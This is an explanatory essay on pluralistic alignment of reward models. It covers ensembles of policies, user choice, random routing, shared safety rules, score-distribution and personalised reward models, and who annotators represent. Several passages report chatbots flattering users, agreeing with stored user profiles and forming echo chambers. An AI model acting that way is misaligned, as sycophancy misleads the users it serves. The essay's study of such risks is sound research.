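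### Show several views, let the user choose, or sample

Once each reward model has its own policy, Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use them. The first is to collect an answer from every policy and either show the answers side by side or combine them into one statement. The café user would see both the frank and the warm advice and know that opinions differ. Side-by-side answers take longer to read, and a combined statement can lose the differences again. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

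Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, review the case for showing several voices at once. They argue that one polished answer gives people little reason to look for gaps or weigh alternatives. But in one experiment they describe, several AI agents changed people's opinions on contested topics more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. If five of six policies advised the café user to resign, the user might follow the majority. Ghosh and colleagues warn of this pressure when the voices are unbalanced, and note that researchers have mostly tested such systems with automated measures or expert annotators instead of real users.

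The second way is to let the user choose a policy. This avoids guessing what people want, but someone has to describe what each policy values. Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't use annotators' identities, so its models come without descriptions. A model trained on the errors of earlier ones may not favour anything with a simple name. People may also choose badly. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred those chatbots.

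The third way is to pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. Over many requests, the answers roughly represent the population. Halpern and colleagues recommend this especially for creative work, where variety is useful. For personal advice, users would again experience the shifting priorities that come with random routing. With weights of 60% and 40%, two requests from the same person would go to different policies 48% of the time.

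Even the match with the population is approximate, because calibration is based on which answer each model prefers, not how often its policy gives that answer. The two café reward models prefer different answers, which matches an evenly divided population. But random routing between their policies gives the frank answer 57% of the time instead of 50%.

### Steady values, disclosure and shared rules

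Developers could instead assign each user one policy at random and keep it fixed. The answers would still represent the population as a whole, but some users would be stuck with values they don't share. A fixed policy is therefore much easier to defend if users can choose it and change it later. Users might also want different settings for different subjects, such as candid answers about business and comforting ones about illness.

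Users can only make this choice if they know which values apply. A notice such as "This setting puts serious risks before encouragement" would be more useful to them than a model's name, as long as it is true. Developers could check it by measuring how often each policy puts risks first on prompts where the two goals conflict, and repeat the check after every update. They should also tell users when another policy takes over, including for safety reasons.

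Some rules could stay the same for everyone. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for personalising reward models, suggests combining personalised models with a shared safety model that filters or constrains answers. In best-of-n selection, the system could discard any answer that breaks a shared rule, then pick the remaining answer that the user's reward model scores highest. If one rule required clear warnings about serious threats to a user's savings, the frank and warm café policies would both give the warning, but in different tones. Shared rules on refusals would also stop people from resubmitting a request until it reached a more permissive policy.

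People may not agree on what is safe, though. LMArena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers disagreed most sharply about refusals, so a fixed rule on refusals would override one group's preferences. The justification for a fixed rule is that harmful answers can affect people other than the user who chose the policy.

### One model that predicts a range of scores

A single reward model can record disagreement by predicting a range of scores instead of one number. One design predicts an average score m and a standard deviation s for each answer. The chance that an annotator prefers the first answer is then

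P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a given number. Doubling every m and every s leaves P unchanged, so votes between pairs cannot determine how large the spread is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this by adding two labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low and a high bar of quality. In the experiments, other reward models or language models supplied these labels, so the estimated spread partly reflects their judgements instead of the annotators'.

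A bell curve also has only one peak, so it represents two opposing camps as wide uncertainty around a middle score that neither camp would give. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by predicting a probability for each possible rating. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A small network turns random noise into a score in several steps, and repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of scores that can have several peaks.

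Wang and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2 answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The model predicted separate clusters of scores for 63.2% of answers with both high and low ratings, and for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. It evidently detects some real disagreement, but it also often predicts disagreement where people roughly agreed.

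Separate predictions for each answer can't show who disagrees with whom. Suppose the frank and warm answers each get a 0 from half the annotators and a 4 from the other half. If the same half gave both 4s, everyone is indifferent between the two answers. If each half gave a 4 to a different answer, everyone has a strong preference, and letting people choose between two policies would help them all. The predicted ranges are the same in both cases.

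The developer also has to decide how to use the range. One rule that Wang and colleagues tested subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from the average score. It improved best-of-n results by less than 0.4 points. Like other cautious rules, it penalises answers on which groups' values differ.

### A reward model for each person

Personalised reward models are meant to predict what a particular user would choose. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that infers a user's tastes from a few of their comparisons and scores answers accordingly. On language datasets with conflicting preferences, it was 10% to 25% more accurate than earlier methods. Poddar and colleagues also put different users' scores on a common scale before training a policy.

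In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, but the method that was best on average, which also learned from other users, did up to 6% better. One simulated user agreed with the majority's choices only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, while the method that was best on average captured them only partly and an ordinary reward model failed to capture them.

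Reward models are hard to personalize for new users, who have not yet supplied any preference data. One method used 30 to 300 comparisons per person to come close to the accuracy of fully trained individual models, but even 30 is a lot to ask of someone who wants advice about a café. Accuracy may also be too low for delicate choices. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict individual users' preferences, the best model scored below 76% in every subject area, and larger models were not reliably better.

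Personalisation can also damage a reward model's other abilities. When Dong and colleagues trained a general-purpose reward model on individual users' preferences, its results on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The declines were substantial on both synthetic datasets, including one in which users differed only in the expertise, detail and style they wanted. The decline in safety there was probably a side effect of training rather than something users had asked for. This is a good reason to keep shared safety rules outside the personalised model.

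A system that learns what people like may also learn to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that language models inappropriately agreed with a view more often when they had a profile of a user who shared it. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect on real users is unknown. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots could create an echo chamber around each user, because personalised messages are more persuasive and the chatbot also moves towards the user's opinions.

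A personalised policy could instead use an optimistic user's profile to explain the café's risks in terms the user will take seriously. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because a few shared policies leave less room for extreme tailoring. But a user who always picks the warm policy could still hear mostly encouragement.

### Whose judgement counts?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of a wider public. Each role implies a different response when two annotator pools conflict:

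| Role of the annotators | What the conflict means | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | At least one pool has misunderstood the designers | Choose the labels the designers agree with, clarify the instructions, and use one model |
| Give evidence about facts | At least one pool is wrong | Check the facts, and give more weight to people with relevant knowledge |
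| Give evidence about preferences | Both pools may be right about different people | Estimate how common each preference is among users, and preserve the shares |
| Speak for a public | The public is divided | Settle the conflict by a procedure that both sides have reason to accept |

Two pools may also conflict because their annotators have different roles. Coyne quotes Ouyang and colleagues as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They selected annotators partly for agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Reward models trained on two such pools could differ even if the annotators had the same values. Vague instructions can create the same difference in roles within one pool, with some annotators guessing what the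 company wants and others giving their own opinion.

Ordinary annotator pools have a weak claim to speak for a public, and nobody has given their majorities the authority to decide for one. Coyne argues that to speak for a public, a pool would need to be random or representative, and the developer would have to accept its decisions. OpenAI's early annotators were 53% Southeast Asian and 89% university-educated, according to figures cited by Ghosh and colleagues.

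Majority rule may not be enough, even with a representative pool of annotators. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote when they can expect to win others. If the same 40% lost on every trade-off prompt, they would no longer have that reason, and it would be fairer for a share of the policies to reflect their values.

Coyne recommends separating the questions that annotators answer instead of choosing one role for all of them. Whether the café's rent is too high for its likely income is a matter of evidence. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the designers, because it is their product, though they could let users choose. Whether a chatbot may ever play down a threat to someone's savings affects the public more, so a representative group has a better claim to decide it. Someone would still have to weigh the answers against one another, and Coyne accepts that someone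 must decide who that is.

Some proposals try to build representation into the reward models. In jury learning, an earlier method that Coyne discusses, the developer chooses which annotators determine a model's output and in what proportions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats personalised reward models as potential jurors and adds a stage of "democratic filtering". Both make it clearer whose preferences count. But a developer can train a model to predict a person's choices without that person agreeing to let it vote for them, and in jury learning the developer still selects the jury.

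Developers also remain responsible for choices they present as someone else's. Coyne warns that a company could claim to follow experts or the public while keeping control. If a company chose the suppliers, wrote their instructions and set the weights, it can't blame the annotators when a user receives harmful advice. Letting users choose a policy doesn't remove this responsibility, because the company decided which policies to offer and which one is the default.
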